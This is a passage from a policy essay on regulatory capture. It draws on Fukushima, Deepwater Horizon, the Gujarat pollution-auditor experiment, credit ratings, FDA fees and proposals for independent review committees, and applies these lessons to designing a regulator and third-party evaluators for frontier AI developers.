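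In its summary, quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, the Fukushima commission blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and called the accident "manmade". It thought the root causes lay in organisations and rules rather than in individuals' competence. The commission rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami, because the company and the regulators had deliberately put off decisions despite several chances to act, as Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reported.

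This is the strongest of the cases under Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest was clear enough to debate, since a reactor's cooling should survive any flood its owner has reason to expect. The delays formed a pattern, affecting earthquake checks as well as tsunami and blackout protection. The companies had a motive and lobbied for the delays they got. A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes the parliamentary inquiry's complaint about TEPCO's "manipulative management culture" and large influence over government regulators.

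But lobbying may not explain all of NISA's leniency. Japan imports nearly all its oil and gas, so the ministry would probably have favoured nuclear power even if the utilities had never lobbied it. The law was also weak. Precautions against the worst accidents had been voluntary since 1992, and NISA had no clear power to make old plants meet new standards.

Reasonable people could also disagree about the tsunami estimate, because it relied on a disputed theory about where large earthquakes could occur. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that the state did not owe evacuees compensation. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built for the estimated wave would not have stopped the real one, which was larger. The decision weakens the claim that a stricter NISA would have prevented the disaster, though a regulator can be captured even if its leniency does not change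 the outcome.

In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA. Parliament placed it outside the industry ministry, gave itself a vote on the appointment of the five commissioners, and restricted staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power. Old reactors must now meet new standards before restarting. The parliamentary commission had also asked parliament to set up a permanent committee to oversee the new regulator.

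The separation still stands. In November 2024 the Authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it. But the industry ministry has regained some power. A 2023 law let it decide how long a reactor may operate, leaving the Authority to check the safety of ageing plants. One of the Authority's five commissioners had voted against the change.

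### Offshore drilling: the MMS and Deepwater Horizon

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. Leasing brought in billions of dollars a year, and politicians strongly supported it. A strict safety decision could delay that income, and nobody would notice if the decision prevented an accident.

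Two reports by the Interior Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, exposed close ties between the agency and the industry. The first, in 2008, said that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of energy companies, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The worst conduct was in a Denver office that sold oil the government had received in place of cash. The second, in May 2010, found that safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies they inspected. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there and found no violations.

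The misconduct proven in these reports does not explain the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Most of the gifts to inspectors dated from before 2007, and a different office supervised the well BP was drilling from the rig. The industry's more ordinary influence had probably done more harm. In the 1990s the MMS wanted to require companies to adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry objected, and the agency kept them voluntary until after the disaster. The agency also copied many of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's standards and lobbied on its behalf. Federal rules included no instructions for carrying out or interpreting the main test of whether a well's seal was holding.

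The MMS had to rely on BP's judgement in many of these matters, and it did not always enforce the rules it had. The engineer who approved the drilling permit later testified that he had not checked for the required proof that the well's emergency shut-off device could cut the drill pipe. He said nobody had ever told him to look for it. On 16 April 2010 BP asked to change its procedure for closing the well, and the MMS agreed the same day. Four days later the rig exploded, killing 11 people, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over the next three months.

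In January 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama blamed the Deepwater Horizon blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, and traced those mistakes to poor management. It also concluded that the government had put revenue ahead of safety for years and had let its technical expertise fall behind the industry's. It recommended that Congress create an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, led by a director with a fixed term.

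Lack of staff explains much of the MMS's record. In 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf, while drilling was moving into ever deeper water. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's collection, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan doubts that capture explains the agency's behaviour. He argues that the MMS emphasised production and revenue because presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted it to. This plausibly explains the agency's overall priorities, but it explains the voluntary safety systems less well, because the agency proposed a stricter rule and retreated when companies objected. On the whole, the MMS looks like a weak regulator that gave way to the industry on some important issues.

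Obama's administration broke up the MMS without waiting for Congress. By 2011, one bureau handled leasing, another enforced safety, and an office elsewhere in the Interior Department collected the revenue (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*, 2026). The Interior Secretary made all these changes by order, so a later Secretary could reverse them the same way.

On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged leasing and safety in a single agency but left revenue collection separate. Burgum argued that two bureaus had duplicated each other's management and that one could deploy its experts better. The safety regulations adopted since 2010 remain in force.

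In his order, Burgum accepts that collecting revenue could conflict with regulating safety, but denies that leasing poses a similar problem. According to the order, reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to companies' operational failures, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". But a company can cause an accident that a better regulator would have prevented. As E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* points out, the reviewers also called for separating safety enforcement from lease sales, a recommendation the order leaves out.

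The merger may not be a case of capture. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer whose comments appear in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said it followed years of discussion about efficiency, not pressure from oil companies. The offshore industry's trade association welcomed the merger, but that does not prove the industry brought it about. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of offshore regulation have warned the merger could weaken oversight.

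Democratic lawmakers have asked Congress's audit office to examine the merger, which they say may remove the "firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety (Office of Rep. Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The administration also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent. Supporters of the merger can fairly reply that nobody has shown the separation made drilling safer. No American offshore spill since 2010 has come close to the size of Deepwater Horizon's, but spills that large were extremely rare before 2010 too.

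The merged agency already has reason to promote development. *Trump Administration Sets Date for First Seabed Mining Lease Auction*, a Maritime Executive report on the agency's first such auction, quotes the acting director, Mike Olsen, calling critical minerals "a vital strategic asset in global competition". Olsen is now also responsible for safety enforcement. People often describe frontier AI in similar terms, and the FRONTIER Act would put its new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Congress could put the office elsewhere or protect its independence by law. Japan separated safety from promotion by statute in 2012, and so far that separation has lasted better than the one in the Gulf.

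### The regulators nobody investigates

All three cases are well known because they ended in disaster, which makes them a misleading sample. After a crash or an explosion, investigators can obtain private emails, staff surveys and sworn testimony. Hardly anyone collects such evidence from an agency whose industry has had no accident. It is hard to know whether the 43 per cent in the FAA survey is alarming or normal, because the same questions were not put to staff at a safety regulator with a good reputation.

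Suppose 100 regulators all hire from the industries they oversee and meet companies often, and five of those industries suffer disasters for unrelated reasons. Investigators would find close ties in all five cases and might well blame them, even though the other 95 regulators had the same ties. To find out whether closeness is dangerous, researchers would need to compare accident rates in these industries with rates in industries whose regulators keep their distance. Studying only disasters can also make capture look rarer than it is, because nobody investigates a captured regulator whose industry has been lucky.

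Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the best-known regulator who resisted pressure. In September 1960, a month after she started work there, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The company could begin selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and declared the application incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, a new 60-day period began.

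Richardson-Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage, and she asked the company for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That autumn, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 confirmed cases, several of them caused by tablets the company had given doctors to try on patients.

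Kelsey faced much the same pressures as officials at the FAA and NISA. The company knew more about its product, had produced most of the evidence and stood to lose money from every delay. But the law required the company to show that the drug was safe, and Kelsey knew enough to see that it had not. She also found evidence beyond what the company had supplied. An AI regulator could give its officials similar advantages by making developers prove that a model is safe enough to release and by paying for independent tests.

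Kelsey's case is also a selected example, remembered because she turned out to be right. Americans know she was right because the drug caused harm in countries that approved it. If thalidomide had been harmless, her 18 months of questions might have looked like needless obstruction. An AI regulator that kept a dangerous model from being released anywhere would have no such comparison, and the developer could keep insisting that the model was safe.

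## Which rules on money, staff and auditors reduce capture?

The best evidence of how much a single rule matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in western India, who were in much the same position as a private evaluator hired by an AI developer. The experiment changed the rules for some companies and left the others alone. Comparisons like this are better evidence than case histories such as Boeing's and Kelsey's, which cannot isolate one rule's effect because the regulators in them differed in many ways at once.

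### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. For most of them, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid its auditor, but the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

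*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards hardly worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the board tried a different arrangement on the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random, 233 plants, and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

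- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the colleges made surprise visits to plants in the old system, which let the researchers compare each auditor's figures with an independent measurement. Auditors in the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant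 complied. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the cut at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

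The board's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. Honest evaluators would likewise achieve little if an AI regulator ignored what they found.

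The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. The estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap a few extreme readings, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine. Because they introduced the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning work despite the spot checks. Without spot checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side.

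Gujarat adopted the approach statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say in the choice either. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, reports that the scheme kept the random assignment, the fixed fee and the rechecking. It says reform was unusually easy there because a court had ordered the audits, citizens were angry about pollution, and even the industry agreed that the old system was not working. Leading AI developers might be less cooperative, because a lenient audit of a frontier model is worth far more to them than a cheap audit was to a textile mill.

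India's national rules of August 2025 also assign environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need a pooled fund, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

### Ratings that borrowers pay for

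Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when the rated company chooses its rater. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors once paid for these grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers (known as issuers) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's grades for the same bonds. During the four years when only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $222,000 a year in 2010 dollars.

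A higher grade may be more accurate rather than biased, since a company that pays an agency may also show it private information. Later research on the same switch found that S&P's ratings became relatively better at predicting defaults. Similarly, an AI evaluator on good terms with a developer may see more of its systems. A legal right to the information, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would give evaluators that access without their having to stay on good terms with the developer.

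Making the users of a rating pay for it would not remove the conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards what the paying investors want, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated shareholders who scrutinise the ratings. Businesses that have built products on an AI model would have a similar reason to want it to pass.

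After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to stop issuers from choosing their own credit raters. A provision in the US Code (2020) directs the SEC to set up a system that assigns raters to structured products, such as bundles of mortgages, unless it finds a better alternative. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) studied the idea and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but did not create the system. A legislature that wants AI evaluators assigned would do better to require it in the statute than to let an agency decide later, after the industry has had years to argue against it.

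### Assigning a handful of AI evaluators

Random assignment can work even with only three evaluators, because a reputation for leniency brings in no extra work when developers cannot choose their evaluator. The fixed fee would work too, provided it covers the cost of serious testing. A regulator could also watch for prices too low to pay for the work, a warning sign that was missed in Gujarat.

A small pool of evaluators weakens the threat of dismissal. Suppose an evaluator could gain $1 million from a developer by overlooking a problem, perhaps through a separate consulting contract. If the regulator rechecks one assessment in five and always detects a false one, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make the deal unprofitable. If rechecks detect only half of the false assessments, it must exceed $10 million. Losing a licence might cost an evaluator that much, but a regulator with few replacements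 may be unwilling to revoke one. A ban on evaluators selling other services to developers would be easier to enforce, since it removes the gain instead of relying on the penalty.

Spot checks are also harder in AI. Two competent teams testing whether a model can help make a weapon may get different answers because one wrote better prompts or had more time, whereas competent teams sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. A regulator could rerun the evaluator's own tests from its records, which would expose invented results, and ask a second team to look for dangers the first had missed. Only the rerun should automatically affect an evaluator's pay, because a missed danger might be due to bad luck rather than dishonesty.

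If three private evaluators act as the second team for one another, each has a reason to go easy on the others. A public second team would at least have no commercial reason to do so. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine industries and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do much of the rest, such as auditing a developer's security, under public oversight. They roughly estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. Their study describes how industries divide the task but does not measure which division works best.

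The Gujarat auditors gave plants notice of their visits, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. A developer could similarly submit a more cautious model than the one customers use, so evaluators should be free to test the released version without warning. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where starting with a new client is expensive, as it is in financial auditing.

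Random assignment stops evaluators from competing for developers' business, and some people hope that competition will improve evaluation. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that companies buy oversight from competing private regulators, much like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Clark works at Anthropic. A regulator could keep some competition by giving more assignments to evaluators whose results hold up best when rechecked, which would reward accuracy instead of popularity with developers.

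### Fees, levies and deadlines

The FDA is the usual example of a regulator that depends on industry money. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the review of their products, and in return the FDA has aimed to decide most applications by set deadlines. Congress renews the programme every five years, after the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. In their original figures, the drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and they were also more likely to receive a severe safety warning.

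FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and disputed the result. Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction but defended their main conclusion. Because few drugs are withdrawn, a few wrong dates can change the estimate substantially. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible, but the original figures are too uncertain to rely on.

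Even if the link is real, it is evidence about deadlines more than about fees. An agency funded entirely by taxes would face the same rush if Congress gave it the same deadlines. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation, von Knebel says that the FDA's dependence on fees has been associated with faster approvals and more safety withdrawals, but this evidence can't establish that. Faster approval also helps patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved more years of life than patients could have lost to the withdrawn drugs, even on pessimistic assumptions.

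Faster approval may be less worthwhile for AI than for drugs, since one bad approval could do more harm than many early releases do good. A 30-day limit like the one in Hassabis's plan would put testers under the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers. The law could stop the clock whenever a developer owes the regulator an answer, so that developers don't gain by answering slowly. It could also state that a missed deadline does not count as approval.

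How a fee is set probably matters more than who pays it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must also recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it oversees, but Congress decides how large that budget is. The companies can lobby Congress over the total, and in 2018 they won a cap on some of the fees. But the Commission does not have to promise them faster reviews to get its budget renewed, and a reactor owner cannot switch to another regulator.

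Before the financial crisis, American mortgage lenders could choose their federal supervisor by changing the type of charter they held, and each supervisor relied on fees from the institutions it oversaw. Countrywide, then one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Senate investigators later found that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of that office's revenue, and that the office's leaders had been reluctant to act against the bank, which failed in 2008. Congress then abolished the office.

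An AI levy could follow the nuclear model. Congress would set a formula, perhaps based on each developer's spending on computing power, and every developer above a threshold would pay whether or not it applied for a licence. The regulator would need a reserve, because with so few developers a merger or bankruptcy could eliminate much of its income. Companies could still ask legislators to cut the agency's budget, but they would have to do so publicly and together, which is harder than pressing an official whose budget they supply.

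### Officials with somewhere else to go

Economists disagree about whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient. In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, many of whom leave for the law firms that file applications. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them. Those patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

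In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about the SEC. They followed the careers of 336 of its lawyers across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private firms that defend such cases had been tougher than their colleagues, although part of the sample showed signs of leniency. These firms want lawyers who can win, which gives SEC lawyers who hope to join them a reason to show that skill in their cases.

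Differences in the kind of work could explain both findings. Hardly anyone else looks at an examiner's many decisions, so favours are easy to hide and strictness does not build a reputation, whereas a lawyer's court cases are public. Most work at an AI regulator would be closer to the examiner's, because officials would read confidential files and their likely next employer would be the developer itself. The agency could make the work more like the lawyer's by publishing technical findings under the names of the people who made them, as far as security allows. A developer's safety team would then have reason to hire a tester for finding a dangerous flaw rather than for being lenient.

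In a 1992 study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite questioned whether capture is a single condition. They distinguished inspectors who identified with the industry, sympathised with a home's difficulties in meeting the standards, or were reluctant to be tough. An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others, and movement between industry and government jobs explained only a little of the variation in them. If AI officials are similar, a ban on taking industry jobs would miss many of those who are too lenient. But nursing homes do not pay salaries like those at frontier AI developers, so money may have tempted these inspectors less.

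Cooling-off periods bar officials from joining or lobbying for the industry for some time after they leave office. This reduces what a company can offer them, as in the collusion model. Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found evidence that officials take these restrictions seriously. In the United States, they apply to federal employees above a certain salary, and some officials appear to have kept their pay just below that threshold to avoid them.

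Laffont and Tirole saw that such bans deter scarce experts, and this drawback could be severe in AI. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 at the agency and could earn $1 million at a developer. If she spent a two-year ban in another job that paid $200,000, she would lose $1.6 million. Many good candidates would refuse to join the agency on those terms.

A narrower rule would deter fewer recruits. An official who had worked on one developer's licence might be barred only from joining that developer for a year or two, while the agency kept paying part of her salary. She could still join a university, an evaluator or another developer. However, an official could please a future employer by being harsh to its rival. Senior officials, who decide many cases and could more easily find other work, should face the longer and broader ban.

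The risk of capture may be highest in the months before an official leaves. von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office. An agency can require staff to declare job talks with a company as soon as they begin, and take them off that company's files the same day. It should apply similar rules to people arriving from industry, including those on loan. Recruits from AI developers may own shares worth more than a lifetime of government pay, so the rules should cover these shares as well as job ties, which may be the smaller interest.

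### A seat for the public

In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party to the otherwise private dealings between regulator and company, an idea they called tripartism. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. A company that wanted a lenient deal would have to win over the group as well as the officials. If the officials gave in, the group could enforce the law itself.

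The group could be captured too, for instance through donations or flattering access. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making its position contestable, so that rival groups could expose a captured group and replace it. They also recognised that a group could be so zealous that it blocks reasonable agreements. Its supporters may reward it for fighting, even when a compromise would make the public safer.

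Tripartism would be hard to apply fully to frontier AI, because some test results may have to stay secret and developers would fear for their trade secrets. A few of the public interest group's experts could get security clearances and read the whole file, but other groups could not easily tell whether those experts had become too lenient with developers. The arrangement would be safer if the cleared experts served fixed terms and could publish a short dissent that gave their conclusion without the dangerous details.

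A seat also gives little influence if the industry holds most of the others. The European Commission's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members, von Knebel notes, and it dropped proposed "red lines" against uses such as autonomous weapons in favour of what industry members called a "positive vision". Funding matters as much as the number of seats. Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and attend its hearings. A similar grant from an AI regulator could cover computing time and a few technical staff. Without these, a public-interest group could only comment on the developer's account.

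### Open records and protected sources

Outsiders can watch a regulator without having a seat on it if they know whom it meets. The US Federal Communications Commission generally requires people who privately lobby its decision-makers on a pending rule to file a summary of their arguments, usually within two business days. These summaries are more useful than a list of names and dates because opponents can answer an argument only if they know what it is. Two Peruvian regulators go further by publishing a table of the comments on a proposal and explaining why they accepted or rejected each one.

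Disclosing contacts with industry does not prevent a regulator from siding with it openly. von Knebel counts the Commission's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules as an example of capture, and its disclosure rule was in force at the time. The change of president could also explain the repeal. Disclosure can also lead people to talk over dinner or in private messages instead. It would still take little effort for an AI regulator, which would deal with so few companies that it could log every substantive contact.

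Some facts come out only if an insider reveals them. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed more than the SEC had. Employees were much more active in exposing fraud in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Rewards may invite some weak claims, but an agency can reject those, and it can't investigate dangers it never hears about.

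California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Laws of this kind usually focus on the company, but an AI regulator's own staff would need protection as well. The first person to notice capture may be an engineer whose manager has overruled her. FAA managers, for example, overruled specialists who objected to Boeing's designs. An engineer in that position cannot safely report the problem to the managers who caused it, so she needs someone outside the agency who has the right to see its files and enough technical knowledge to judge her claim.

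## Why might a committee that reviews the regulator help, and why might it fail?

An agency engineer whose managers have overruled her could take her evidence to a reviewing committee that is separate from the regulator and examines its work. The committee could conduct regular effectiveness reviews, which assess whether the regulator is achieving its purpose, and cause investigations, which examine why an accident or near miss happened, including what the regulator did or failed to do beforehand.

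A regulator can try to do both jobs itself, but it has reasons to do them badly. To review its effectiveness honestly, it would have to question its own priorities. Policy Exchange's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* notes that an industry may influence which issues a regulator examines, and that outsiders may find this harder to spot than influence over a decision. An AI agency might handle every licence application properly but never examine the models that developers use only internally. Its annual report would list the applications but might not mention those models. Policy Exchange therefore wants outsiders to review and challenge regulators' priorities regularly.

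If the agency investigated the cause of a disaster, it would be judging its own earlier decision. If it approved a model in March that caused a disaster in June, a finding that the danger was visible in March would embarrass whoever signed the approval. Canada's Department of Transport was once in this position. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) describes how the department set aviation safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed airlines and crews, and then investigated the crashes. Concern about its independence grew until the government gave the investigations to a separate board.

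Agencies do sometimes criticise themselves. Howard Davies chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority until 2003. In *Comments on Ross Levine's paper “The governance of financial regulation”*, he recalls that the Authority published embarrassing internal audits of its work on the insurer Equitable Life and the bank Northern Rock, and changed its practices as a result. But both companies' troubles were already public, so the Authority could hardly have kept quiet. Davies accepts that an agency finds it hard to announce "we are doing a bad job" when nobody has yet noticed.

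### The Sentinel

The most developed proposal for a reviewing committee comes from finance. Ross Levine, then an economist at Brown University, argued in *The Governance of Financial Regulation* (2010) that American regulators had known about many of the dangers behind the 2008 crisis and had the power to act, but chose not to. He proposed a new public body, called the Sentinel, to watch them.

In one of Levine's examples, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decided in 1996 to let banks hold less capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) if they bought credit default swaps (contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults). A bank with $10 billion of ordinary commercial loans could cut its capital from about $800 million to under $200 million. The swaps protected a bank only if the seller could pay, and by 2007 the insurer AIG had about $500 billion of exposure to these and related contracts,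 with about $100 billion of capital for its whole business. Levine cites evidence that the Federal Reserve knew of growing problems by 2004 and of AIG's weakness by 2006, yet it kept the rule.

Levine is harsher on the SEC. In 2004 the SEC took on supervision of the five largest investment banks, but had only seven people to examine parent companies with more than $4 trillion in assets. It did not complete an inspection of any of the banks in the 18 months before they collapsed or needed rescue. In 2007 an SEC official told Congress that the programme was successful.

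The Sentinel's only power would be to demand information from regulators and financial companies, which could not refuse on grounds of confidentiality. It would publish what it collected, after a delay if necessary. Its only duty would be to report each year to the legislature and the executive on how financial rules and supervision affected the public. The president would appoint its senior members, with the Senate's approval, for long, staggered terms. They could not take pay from the financial industry, even after leaving. Levine wanted a large staff paid market salaries, including people who had held senior jobs in finance.

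He argued that a regulator with a monopoly on information and expertise never has to defend its decisions to anyone who can contradict it. A regulator may also fear losing credibility with the companies if it reverses its approval of a practice. The Sentinel would have approved nothing, so it could recommend a reversal without admitting a mistake. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2012) made the same proposal at book length in *Guardians of Finance*.

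Davies agreed with much of this history but put more weight on what he called "groupthink". He said that regulators, central bankers and politicians all believed markets corrected themselves, and that members of Parliament attacked him for regulating too much whenever he appeared before them. If he is right, a Sentinel founded in 2004 might have recruited people with the same belief and reported no problems.

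In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, led by Brooksley Born, called for more openness in the privately traded derivatives market, which included credit default swaps. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the SEC opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted the market from oversight. This episode counts against Levine's argument, because a public warning from an expert agency failed. A Sentinel might have been more persuasive because it would not have gained authority by winning the argument. It could also have published what the Federal Reserve later learned about the banks' exposure, which Congress would otherwise have struggled to obtain.

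Davies's deeper objection is that no panel of experts can determine what the public interest is. Many people thought subprime lending served the public interest because it helped poor families buy homes. An AI committee would face similar disputes, such as whether a safer model is worth a six-month delay. It could avoid some of them by judging the regulator against the law's stated purpose. If the law forbids releasing any model that makes a biological weapon significantly easier to build, the committee can ask how often officials allowed exceptions and on what evidence. It would still have to judge what counts as significant.

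Davies also doubted that politicians would pay for a body that answered to almost nobody and ignored the normal limits on public salaries. He suggested that a charitable foundation might fund a private Sentinel instead. This could protect it from politicians, but a private body could not compel anyone to hand over documents, which was the only power Levine gave the Sentinel.

### What AI proposals include

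Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the EU's AI Act would create a Sentinel. The FRONTIER Act's yearly GAO study concerns the verifiers, and under the AI Act the European Commission would evaluate one of its own offices.

Wei and colleagues recommend parts of this idea to reduce capture in AI policy: stronger watchdogs, independent review of regulators' rules, and advisory boards or public advocates. They present these as a starting point for more concrete work. A review of rules alone would miss a regulator that wrote strict rules but did not enforce them, so a committee would also need to see licensing decisions and inspection records.

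*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the bank regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. It proposes that developers, outside testers and others report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass each report to a group of specialists. These groups would be independent of the developer concerned, and any members from AI companies would have to withdraw from cases where they had a conflict of interest. Unlike a Sentinel, which would examine the officials, the groups would respond to risks at the developers.

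Mehta's design includes a public index that could still help a reviewing committee. The index would track how quickly risk was growing across the leading developers, partly by measuring the computing power, autonomy and reach of their models. Officials would have to respond to it publicly but could set safeguards as they saw fit. If the index rose sharply four times and officials never tightened the safeguards, the committee would have a clear pattern to ask them about.

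### Why two bodies may be harder to buy

Laffont and Tirole's bargaining model has one agency, which can hide what it finds. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models several regulators who share the work, none of them devoted to the public good. Splitting the tasks can still reduce capture, under certain assumptions about how the regulators and the company make deals. Hiriart and colleagues explain that each regulator learns different facts and does not know what the others have learned, so the company gains less from a deal with any one of them. For instance, an AI developer might persuade the agency to hide a bad test result without knowing that an engineer had already sent it to the committee.

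Hiriart and colleagues analyse an arrangement closer to a regulator and a separate accident investigator than to a regulator and a review committee. In their model, a company chooses whether to take costly precautions. An inspector may discover before any accident that it has not taken them, and an investigator may discover this afterwards. Either discovery can cost the company money, so it has reason to offer both of them favours in return for silence. If one body does both jobs, the company can spread its favours over every possible outcome. If the jobs are separate, it can safely reward the inspector only when no investigation will expose the deal, so it must offer larger favours in fewer outcomes. The model assumes that large favours are disproportionately hard to deliver.

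Suppose, with invented figures, that a favour worth $1 million to an inspector costs the developer $1 million, one worth $2 million costs it $4 million, and there is a 50% chance of an accident. If the developer can reward the inspector whether or not an accident happens, it can offer the $1 million favour and spend $1 million. If it can reward the inspector only when there is no accident, the favour must be worth $2 million to be equally attractive on average, which doubles the developer's expected cost to $2 million.

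But serious accidents are usually rare. If the chance of one is 1 per cent, the same calculation raises the developer's expected cost by only about 1 per cent. The calculation leaves out any punishment that an investigation might bring, which could be a much stronger deterrent. Even so, it suggests that a committee should not wait for accidents, because officials and developers have more to fear from an effectiveness review in which the committee may open any file in any year.

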